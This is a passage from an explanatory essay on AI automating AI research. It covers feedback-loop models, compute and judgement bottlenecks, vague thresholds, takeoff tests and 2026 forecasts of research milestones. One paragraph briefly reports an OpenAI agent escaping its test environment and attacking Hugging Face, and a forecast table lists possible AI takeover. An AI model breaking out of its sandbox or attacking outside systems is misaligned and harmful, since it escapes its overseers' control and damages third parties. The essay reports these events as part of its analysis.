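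He also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain it. An assessment of only one company could miss this combined effect.

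Nobody has measured the quantities in Burtsev's formula, and he presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations. In his "smooth scaling" scenario, AI's help with research brings AGI forward by 2.7 years even though the reproduction number never reaches the threshold of 1.

### What could weaken the loop

All of these conditions can hold for a while and then fail. The most discussed reason is a shortage of compute. AI researchers may produce ideas faster than the laboratory can test them, and some ideas work well only in large models.

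Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews evidence on this second problem. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM. In one study, it needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM in very small training runs, but one twenty-eighth as much in runs 100 times as large. The advantage grew with scale although the algorithm stayed the same. The study estimated that efficiency rose about 21,000-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, doubling every seven months, but only 155-fold for a small run of fixed size, doubling every 13 months.

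If the 13-month figure applied to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would rise from 15 to about 26 percent per point. But the fixed size in the study was tiny by current standards, and larger runs may let researchers use algorithms that nobody has been able to try. Past progress could therefore overstate or understate future progress.

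AI might also find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Training time is also an obstacle because a large run can take months. But if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Li and colleagues show that in their model any fixed delay rules out infinite progress in finite time, but growth can still keep accelerating.

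Data could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of a training set may help only once, but laboratories can keep creating new practice tasks for their models, and AI could help design them.

Human judgement may be the hardest part of research to replace. If AI can run any experiment but cannot tell which ones are worth running, faster experiments will help less and less. In Anthropic's tests, Claude's judgement still fell well short of researchers' best choices.

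An acceleration can still start despite these limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the other parts dominate. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, making training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a gain of 9 percent. An observer who measured the loop during the first improvement might expect the acceleration to continue. A new kind of algorithm could start another spurt later.

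### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks such losses will dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he accepted that AI had become central to building AI, but expected the frictions to grow as laboratories used more of it.

One friction is that agents are best at improving a single score, whereas leading researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. He writes that when developers refine a trained model, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in doing so without making the model worse at something else.

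Another limit is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem, partly because similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. Like Dean Ball, he thinks the bargaining over who gets the chips is hard to automate.

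Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so a year of fast progress doesn't refute him. His prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is harder to test, because the answer depends on the scale used. A steady rise of 15 points a year on the ECI is linear, but it corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute every year, which is exponential. His argument is strongest as a reason to expect the research gain from each extra point of capability to fall eventually, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising so far.

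### Why nobody would notice the crossing

Suppose the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, increases each month by an amount proportional to *A* raised to some power, called the total elasticity. If the total elasticity is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every month. The table shows how the growth rate changes if the elasticity is slightly lower or higher, with no change in staff or chips.

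| Growth in *A* | Change in growth rate, power of 0.9 | Change in growth rate, power of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 percent lower | 12 percent higher |
| 10-fold | 21 percent lower | 26 percent higher |
| 100-fold | 37 percent lower | 58 percent higher |

At the recent rate of about threefold a year, tenfold growth takes roughly two years. By then, one laboratory's progress would be on course to eventually stall and the other's to eventually explode, but each growth rate would differ from the original by only about a quarter. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that.

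The moment of crossing is even harder to notice. With fixed staff and chips, if the power rises gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, the growth rate falls until the power reaches 1 and rises afterwards, so growth is slowest when the improvement becomes self-sustaining.

Spending on chips can hide either path. Suppose again that algorithms supply half of the growth in capability. With a power of 0.9, algorithmic progress is 21 percent slower after efficiency has grown tenfold. If training compute is by then growing 40 percent faster than before, models improve about 10 percent faster overall, and the loop appears to be strengthening. With a power of 1.1, the same tenfold growth makes models improve about 13 percent faster if compute growth is unchanged. But if compute growth has slowed by a quarter, the overall pace hardly changes, and an observer would miss the acceleration in algorithms.

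Better statistics can't fully solve this. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady progress. This observer knows the original pace and the date of every improvement. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10 percent and the power is 1.1, the observer needs to see about 71 improvements for a 5 percent risk of error. Algorithms would by then be almost 900 times as efficient, which would take about four and a half years if efficiency initially tripled each year.

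Real observers have much less information. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figures on agent use do not measure the return to research. Burtsev adds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Estimating the strength of each link in the loop for each successive generation of models is more informative.

### Which links the newest evidence strengthens

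On 12 November, a week after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Tom Davidson divided the self-improvement loop into three links and informally considered how far METR's findings should change his view of each (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

| Link | Davidson's update | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought | A moderate rise in capability greatly increased the labour available |
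| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck | Progress roughly doubled although the growth of compute had not accelerated |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger | Some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as with new training methods |

The link from capability to labour is part of what Cunningham and colleagues call the research gain from capability, for which they had almost no evidence. METR's findings therefore help most with the weakest part of the September calibration. They do not provide a replacement for the 9 percent figure, which would require knowing how much research effort rose with each point of capability.

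The evidence on compute rules out only the most pessimistic views. If extra labour could at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, and algorithms supplied half of the old growth, AI could not have made overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates, which is above that limit, but METR's uncertainty range includes values below it. Compute could also become a bottleneck later, as labour grows. Anthropic's chips and training runs were growing throughout the period, so its results cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

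Davidson points out that people who doubt AI's part in the speed-up can't dismiss the evidence on that basis alone. If AI supplied little extra labour and progress still doubled, then research effort must be producing more progress than they had thought, which strengthens the link between effort and progress instead. This reasoning holds if the speed-up is real and has a lasting cause. A single discovery that made progress easier for a year would strengthen that link only for that year.

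He sees the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, and writes that it "could go either way". He thinks the AI Futures Project is more confident of an explosion than he is. But he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the acceleration does not sustain itself, and he thinks the world cannot handle even that.

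## Does a gradual transition have a threshold at all?

In models of self-sustaining acceleration, there is a threshold even if nobody can see when it is crossed. Some people who work on AI doubt that the automation of AI research has one. They see this automation as the latest part of a process that began when programmers first used compilers, in which no single step is decisive.

### From compilers to coding agents

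Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, defended this view in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel observed that compilers and better programming languages made programmers more productive without causing an explosion. Karpathy answered that he sees recursive self-improvement as a continuum that includes code editors, tools that check code for mistakes, and search engines. Compilers took over writing low-level instructions for the chip, and coding agents are now taking over more of the programming. He found it hard to say where AI begins.

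In AI Prospects, Eric Drexler describes "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps", and gives an example from AI research. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each of its parameters would affect its errors. Researchers once derived the formulas by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano later automated this work, and many more people could train networks.

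*The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman distinguished this from an AI that rewrites its own code without people. He wrote that progress looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year it is 32 times as large as it was five years before and a thirty-second as large as it will be five years later, so no year is special.

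If each tool took over only part of the work, any line between human and automated research looks arbitrary. Anthropic's account of its own history seems to fit this pattern. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then began using agents that could edit entire files.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AGI in their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Its effects will depend on how businesses and governments use it, which will take decades to work out, so people will be able to judge only in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

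Karpathy also expects AI to leave economic growth at about 2 percent a year, which doesn't follow from the absence of a threshold. His reason is that he couldn't find the effect of computers or the iPhone in the growth figures. Patel agrees that there may be no decisive invention but expects growth to rise anyway. He points to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from roughly 0.2 to 2 percent a year without any single invention being responsible. An economy doubles in about 350 years at the first rate and in 35 at the second. Karpathy was suspicious of the older records. Even so, historians can easily tell the British economy of 1700 from that of 1900, even if they can't name the year the Industrial Revolution arrived.

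Karpathy's later work also makes the continuum harder to defend. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days with training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which also made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. It was tuning a much simpler model than itself, with only 630 lines of training code. But Karpathy predicted that all the leading laboratories would use swarms of such agents and that humans would "(optionally) contribute on the edges", whereas compilers never made programmers optional.

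Critics replied that engineers had automated such searches for years. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison", so he evidently thinks that methods on the same continuum can differ greatly.

### When steady automation has sudden effects

Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of a laboratory's original work every month, and does that work instantly. By the simple bottleneck formula, research is twice as fast after 50 months, 10 times as fast after 90, 20 times after 95, and 100 times after 99. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months, although AI takes over the same amount of work every month.

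So one can accept that automation is gradual and still expect something like a threshold near the end, as Drexler does. He writes that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them "would mean a revolution". The economist Charles Jones, in a passage that Cunningham records, similarly argues that faster growth across the whole economy "requires the vast majority of the weak links to be automated away". Clark's Rubicon, where AI research no longer involves people, also comes at the end of the process.

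Patel suggested that wages might show how close a job is to that end. If AI does 99 percent of the job, the person who does the remaining 1 percent limits how much work gets done, so their pay should rise, then collapse when AI takes over the last part. He wondered whether this was happening to radiologists, but Karpathy doubted it. In AI research, high pay would be an ambiguous sign, because companies also raise pay to compete for staff when they have a lot of money.

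The sudden rise also depends on generous assumptions. The table compares the simple formula with two less favourable cases. In the first, AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people did, instead of instantly. In the second, AI works instantly, but projects used to spend a fifth of their time waiting for chips, and AI cannot shorten that wait.

| Share of staff's work automated | Simple formula | AI only ten times as fast as people | Waiting for chips stays the same |
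|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 times as fast | 5.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 6.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 9.2 times | 4.8 times |

If the wait for chips stays the same, going from 90 to 99 percent automation makes research only about a third faster, and an observer might not notice anything unusual.

The tasks left to people can also grow. At 99 percent automation, people do 1 percent of the original work. But if AI runs so many experiments that people take ten times as long as before to check them, research is only ten times as fast, the same speedup the simple formula gives for 90 percent automation. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

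Automation is also unlikely to advance in equal percentage-point steps. Karpathy learned from self-driving cars to expect a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. Reliability is different from the share of work AI does, but suppose that share also gained a nine every two years. By the simple formula, research would become ten times as fast every two years, an enormous but smooth acceleration with no sudden rise at the end.

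It may be impossible to tell beforehand which of these cases applies. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* discusses a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People who expect fast progress see each newly automated task as a reason to think the rest will follow. People who expect slow progress can answer that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so a rising share of automated tasks only means the next obstacle is nearer. Both groups can explain the same figures, so a laboratory that has automated 90 percent of its research can't tell from that number whether automating the next 9 percent will transform it.

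### Grains and heaps

The continuum argument resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. By this reasoning, a million grains are not a heap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains, the argument works equally well backwards. If a million grains are a heap, and removing one never makes a difference, then a single grain is a heap too.

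Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Some hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, and that nobody can know that number. Others hold that the meaning of "heap" leaves some cases undecided, but neither group concludes that there are no heaps.

The same reasoning leads to equally strange results when applied to AI research. If no tool can turn human research into automated research, then a laboratory with no people, where each AI builds the next, is still doing human research. Run backwards, the argument implies that a programmer with a compiler in 1970 was already doing automated research. Karpathy comes close to accepting this when he says that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time". One can use the words that way, but then needs another term for the laboratory with no people.

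Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness, suggests a practical way to handle borderline cases. A statement that uses a vague word counts as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, false if it is false wherever one could reasonably draw it, and neither otherwise. To apply this to AI research, one lists the reasonable definitions of "automated" and checks a laboratory against each.

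- A laboratory in 2010 had compilers and search engines, but would have stopped if its staff had left. It fails every definition.
- A laboratory whose output would rise if its staff left passes every definition.
- A laboratory where AI writes most of the code, but where progress would stop within weeks without people, passes a definition based on code and fails those based on removing the staff.

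Only the last laboratory is a borderline case, and the right way to describe it is to say which definitions it meets. This method depends on which definitions are on the list. If one of them counted using a search engine as automation, even the 2010 laboratory would be a borderline case, so we need to justify which definitions we include.

Toner explains why this has become a problem only recently. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from meeting any of them, people could use the word without agreeing on exactly what it meant. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

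### Lines that people choose

Without an agreed threshold, anyone can announce that the moment has come. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said in a July 2026 interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment". The interview came out shortly after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, partly because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the singularity is gradual, people could treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived.

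A line can be arbitrary and still be useful. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18. People don't mature overnight, and 17 or 19 might work about as well. But with a fixed age, courts don't have to assess the maturity of everyone who signs a contract, and people know in advance when the rules will change.

A fixed threshold also helps prevent procrastination. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a "mañana paradox", in which it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow, so the task never gets done. A company could put off new safeguards in the same way if each of its models is only slightly more capable than the last. Kapoor and Narayanan reject AGI as a milestone, but they concede that recursive self-improvement could cause some discontinuities, and they want early warning systems for it. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose a threshold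 for issuing a warning.

Age is an unusually good measure, though, because a birth date is easy to check and hard to change. AI's share of a company's code is also easy to check, but the company can raise it by having AI write more code. We also know from billions of cases roughly how mature people are at 18. Nobody has seen a laboratory become fully automated, so we can't tell how far any given line is from the point where the risks become serious. If drawing the line too late is much worse than drawing it too early, this uncertainty is a reason to draw it early.

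Some organisations have replaced the vague threshold with a date. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a commentator's essay, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement on 27 April 2026. The old version let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property. The new version replaces that provision with a fixed date in 2032. A date suits a contract because nobody has to argue about whether a system is AGI, but it would be a poor way to schedule safeguards, since AI might become dangerous long before 2032.

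### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI could take over some parts of the work behind its own progress much earlier than others. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which the institute describes as a rough research note, distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or work with robots to make more chips.

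| Feedback loop | Main delay before AI gets better | How AI would take over the work | Possible speed-up at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model, less to refine one | Fairly quickly, because the tasks are similar, virtual and well documented | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to change the factories and produce enough new chips | More slowly, because the tasks are more varied and less data is available | Highly uncertain, perhaps 2 to 4 times from a fast but narrow chip designer |
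| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Most slowly, because much of the work is physical | Probably the smallest |

The delays limit how sudden a change can be. If AI learned to do every job in chip production tomorrow, the first factory it built would still take years to open. A new training method, by contrast, could be in use within months. Forethought therefore expects software to have the most potential for sudden change.

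How gradually AI takes over the tasks also matters. Companies can quickly train AI on short tasks that people have already recorded, but collecting enough examples of a factory task that takes months is much slower. A laboratory might automate most of its software work in the time a chip manufacturer needs to collect data on a single process.

Forethought also proposes a start and an end for each transition, based on how much progress would speed up if the number of people or AIs rose by 1 percent. The transition starts when the speedup from extra AI is more than a tenth of the speedup from extra people, and ends when it is more than nine-tenths. If 1 percent more people always sped up progress by 0.5 percent, the transition would start when 1 percent more AI sped it up by more than 0.05 percent, and end when 1 percent more AI sped it up by more than 0.45 percent. Taken literally, this definition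 ends the transition while extra people still speed up progress slightly more than extra AI does, which is well before AI does almost all of the work.

Forethought calls these endpoints arbitrary and thinks that, wherever one puts them, the transition could take anywhere from months to decades. Measuring the time between two stated points is still informative because it shows how quickly the situation is changing. If two laboratories reached the end in the same month, one after six months and the other after ten years, the slower one would have had far more time to prepare.

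The loops also affect one another. Forethought expects the software loop to come first. If it makes AI much more capable, AI could take over chip design suddenly, and some of the delays in making chips could shrink. Gradual change in one area could therefore cause abrupt change in another. Estimates of the software speed-up are very speculative. A single date for when AI begins to "drive its own progress" could also be right for software but years too early for chips.

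### Describing the shape of the change

People who study how AI might transform the world call that transformation a "takeoff". In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones without having to say when they began. A takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) records this test.

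Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern history. But it would give more warning than a fast one, because the world would go through at least four years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme year.

AI Impacts applied an equivalent test to history, checking whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was slow, although it eventually changed almost everything.

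The online post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output, and then dominate the economy within a year or two. Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly and total output is the sum of what AI and people produce. The table applies his model to three rates of growth, with human output fixed at 1.

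| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when total output first starts to double in a year | Total output over the four years before that | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.0 | Rises from 1.05 to 3.0 | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | Rises from 1.01 to 2.0 | On the boundary |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | Rises from 1.00 to 1.5 | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, yet the economy in the last row goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year with much less warning than in the other rows. This supports the idea that steady automation can have sudden effects, and it needs no assumption about a last remaining task.

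Christiano originally gave fast takeoff a 30 percent probability, and in his reply he raised this to 40 to 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary. He expected several things to slow takeoff. For example, people and AI produce more together than separately, and the supply of computers will probably grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. He also thought the same takeoff might be slow by one measure of output and fast by another, depending on how each measure values AI research compared with other work.

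The test depends on world output, so its result would come too late for many decisions. If AI spreads as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, output may never double in a year, and the test will give no result. An analyst could apply the same idea to a laboratory by checking whether its pace of progress doubled over a full year before it first doubled within three months. That would give an earlier indication of whether the transition is gradual, although capability indices may be too noisy to measure the pace over three months.

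### When to give a date, a range or several milestones

A single date suits an event that somebody decided or that a written rule defines precisely. Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold dates from its amended share-sale filing of 10 November 2026, and a contract expires on a specific day. If a laboratory agrees to a test in advance, the day it passes is also a fair date to report. A report should state the rule along with the date, because the date means little without it.

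A range is better than a single date when people agree on the definition but can't measure it exactly. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research by May 2027 measured in hours, and by September measured in wages. "Mid-2027" is accurate, and choosing one of the months would be false precision. The range should start on the earliest date at which any reasonable version of the definition was met and end on the date by which all of them were.

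If those dates are many years apart, a range becomes misleading. Suppose a laboratory reaches parity in 2028, when losing the AI would first set it back more than losing the people would, and supremacy in 2034, when it would do better without the people. Reporting that automation arrived "between 2028 and 2034" would make two events with known dates look like one event with an uncertain date, so it is better to name both. The same applies to software and chip production, which may become automated a decade apart.

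People who use a range also have to decide which end matters to them. A company that needs a year to install better security should begin at least a year before the range starts, while a historian can wait until the range ends.

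## Forecasting an event with a disputed definition

Cotra's own forecasts fit her remark that a new definition can double or triple a short forecast. In April 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy up to a year more. Her forecast for when AI "can do AI research" was therefore about two, four or five years, depending on the milestone, with no change in her view of the technology.

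A simple model shows where the extra time comes from. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026 (an uplift of 2), and that the gain, which is the uplift minus one, was doubling every five months. He put Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same growth to other thresholds.

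| Coding uplift required | Doublings of the gain | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.0 | 10 months | June 2027 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 20 times | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 32 times | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 5 to 20 doubles the wait. The growth rate matters about as much. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction for one unusually good model, an uplift of 20 would arrive in November 2027. A reader who sees only the dates "November 2027" and "May 2028" can't tell whether two forecasters disagree about AI or about what they are forecasting.

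### Which milestone each forecast dates

METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to revise their forecasts in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several of these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* and listed some of the events people were forecasting, from AI taking over AI research to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz also quoted Benjamin Todd, who had extended a chart of how much of Anthropic's research is automated.

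| Milestone | Forecaster, 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy in AI research | Cotra, April | Within about two years |
| Parity in AI research | Cotra, April | About two years after adequacy |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, August | Median of November 2027 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead, August | Median of January 2029 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, August | Median of January 2030 |
| Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Todd, November | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
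| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November | Likely during 2027 |
| SAR | Mowshowitz, November | Somewhat under 50 percent during 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Cotra, November | Within a year, by a naive extrapolation |
| AI takeover | Paul Christiano, November | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

Forecasts can show a disagreement about AI only when they are for the same milestone. The three August forecasts for Automated Coder show one, since their medians span more than two years. The November forecasts for SAR differ much less than "likely" and "under 50 percent" suggest, because Mowshowitz added that the chance was "not so far under 50%". Kokotajlo's own August forecasts for two different milestones were further apart, since he put Automated Coder 15 months away and gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029,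 about 28 months away.

A median also doesn't show how wide a forecast's range is. In August, Lifland gave Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. Mowshowitz allows for a slowdown. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities have done much worse at forecasting politics, which increasingly affects how AI develops. Someone could accept all the project's technical estimates and still expect SAR later because they expect governments to intervene.

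### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

On 10 November, all the authors of the update forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They had used several methods.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | Models keep gaining "research taste" at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
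| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capability index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | The project's model is right, and so is its reading of METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The method based on research judgement gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration from automation. The methods based on labour uplift and automation levels also leave out this acceleration, so their dates could be too late. But staff may overestimate their uplift, which would make the date based on labour uplift too early.

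The filtered model does include the feedback. The project's model simulates many futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how much good research judgement is worth. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. SAR had arrived by February 2027 in half of these. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because progress accelerated less sharply between May and November in the simulations that remained.

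Most simulations failed this test, so the February date comes from unusual ones. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few that happen to match one number may be a poor guide to the next year. The research-judgement date of July or September depends less on the model's details.

The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so if the company's staff reports or benchmark scores are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together.

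### From "twice as fast" to 1.7

The 1.7 figure starts from METR's rough estimates that the pace doubled and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1, an additive split attributes 0.8 of the increase to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8.

A multiplicative split treats AI and the other causes as factors that multiply to give 2. AI gets 80 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale:

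2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else

The multiplicative figure rounds to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Dividing today's pace by the pace without AI also gives 1.7, since 2 / 1.2 is about 1.67. The table compares the three calculations, each with AI's share at 80 percent.

| Overall pace | Additive split | Multiplicative split | Pace divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
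| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 3.62 | 2.78 |

At twice the old pace, the choice of calculation hardly matters. METR's uncertainty about the pace, from 1.3 to 3, and AI's share of the acceleration both matter much more. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80 percent, the multiplicative figure would be 1.41. At five times the old pace, though, two people who agreed on every measurement could report speed-ups of 2.8 and 4.2 because they used different calculations.

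The evidence for the share is also harder to check. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网 about the update, the AI Futures Project itself noted that a published curve supports METR's index result of 1.9, while the 80 percent and 1.7 figures have much less public support.

The project compared the estimated 1.7 speed-up from AI at Anthropic with *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. When the team roughly reproduced the scenario with its current model, the speed-up reached 1.7 in about April 2027. If the estimate for Anthropic is right, the real speed-up reached that level five months earlier.

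### How earlier forecasts fared

In other respects, progress had been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and in August 2026 they put it at 70 to 90 percent.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. By then Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028.

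The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025 the project released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027. The definition of the milestone stayed the same, but part of the April change came from a lower estimate of the capability needed to reach it. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, and he reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

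Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best models would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she expected over 100 hours.

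November's estimate surprised even the project's own members. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the project, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

A 4 percent event happens one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't prove that a model is bad. The estimated speed-up could also be too high. Suppose a forecaster trusts the August model and starts with a 4 percent probability that AI's speed-up is as large as METR reported. Suppose also that METR would have published findings like these 60 percent of the time if the speed-up were that large, and 10 percent of the time if it were smaller. Out of 1,000 such cases, the speed-up would be that large in 40, and METR would report it in 24 of them. METR would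 also report it by mistake in 96 of the other 960. After seeing the findings, the forecaster should put the probability of the large speed-up at 24 / 120, or 20 percent.

Those error rates are invented, and METR's access to internal data may justify much more trust in its estimate. But the filtered model treats the 1.7 as certain, so its February date is too early for anyone who still doubts that estimate. Also, the August miss was about the speed-up, not SAR, and nobody yet knows whether the SAR forecasts were too early or too late.

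### Reasons to doubt the November forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later became less comfortable with that position. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives several reasons.

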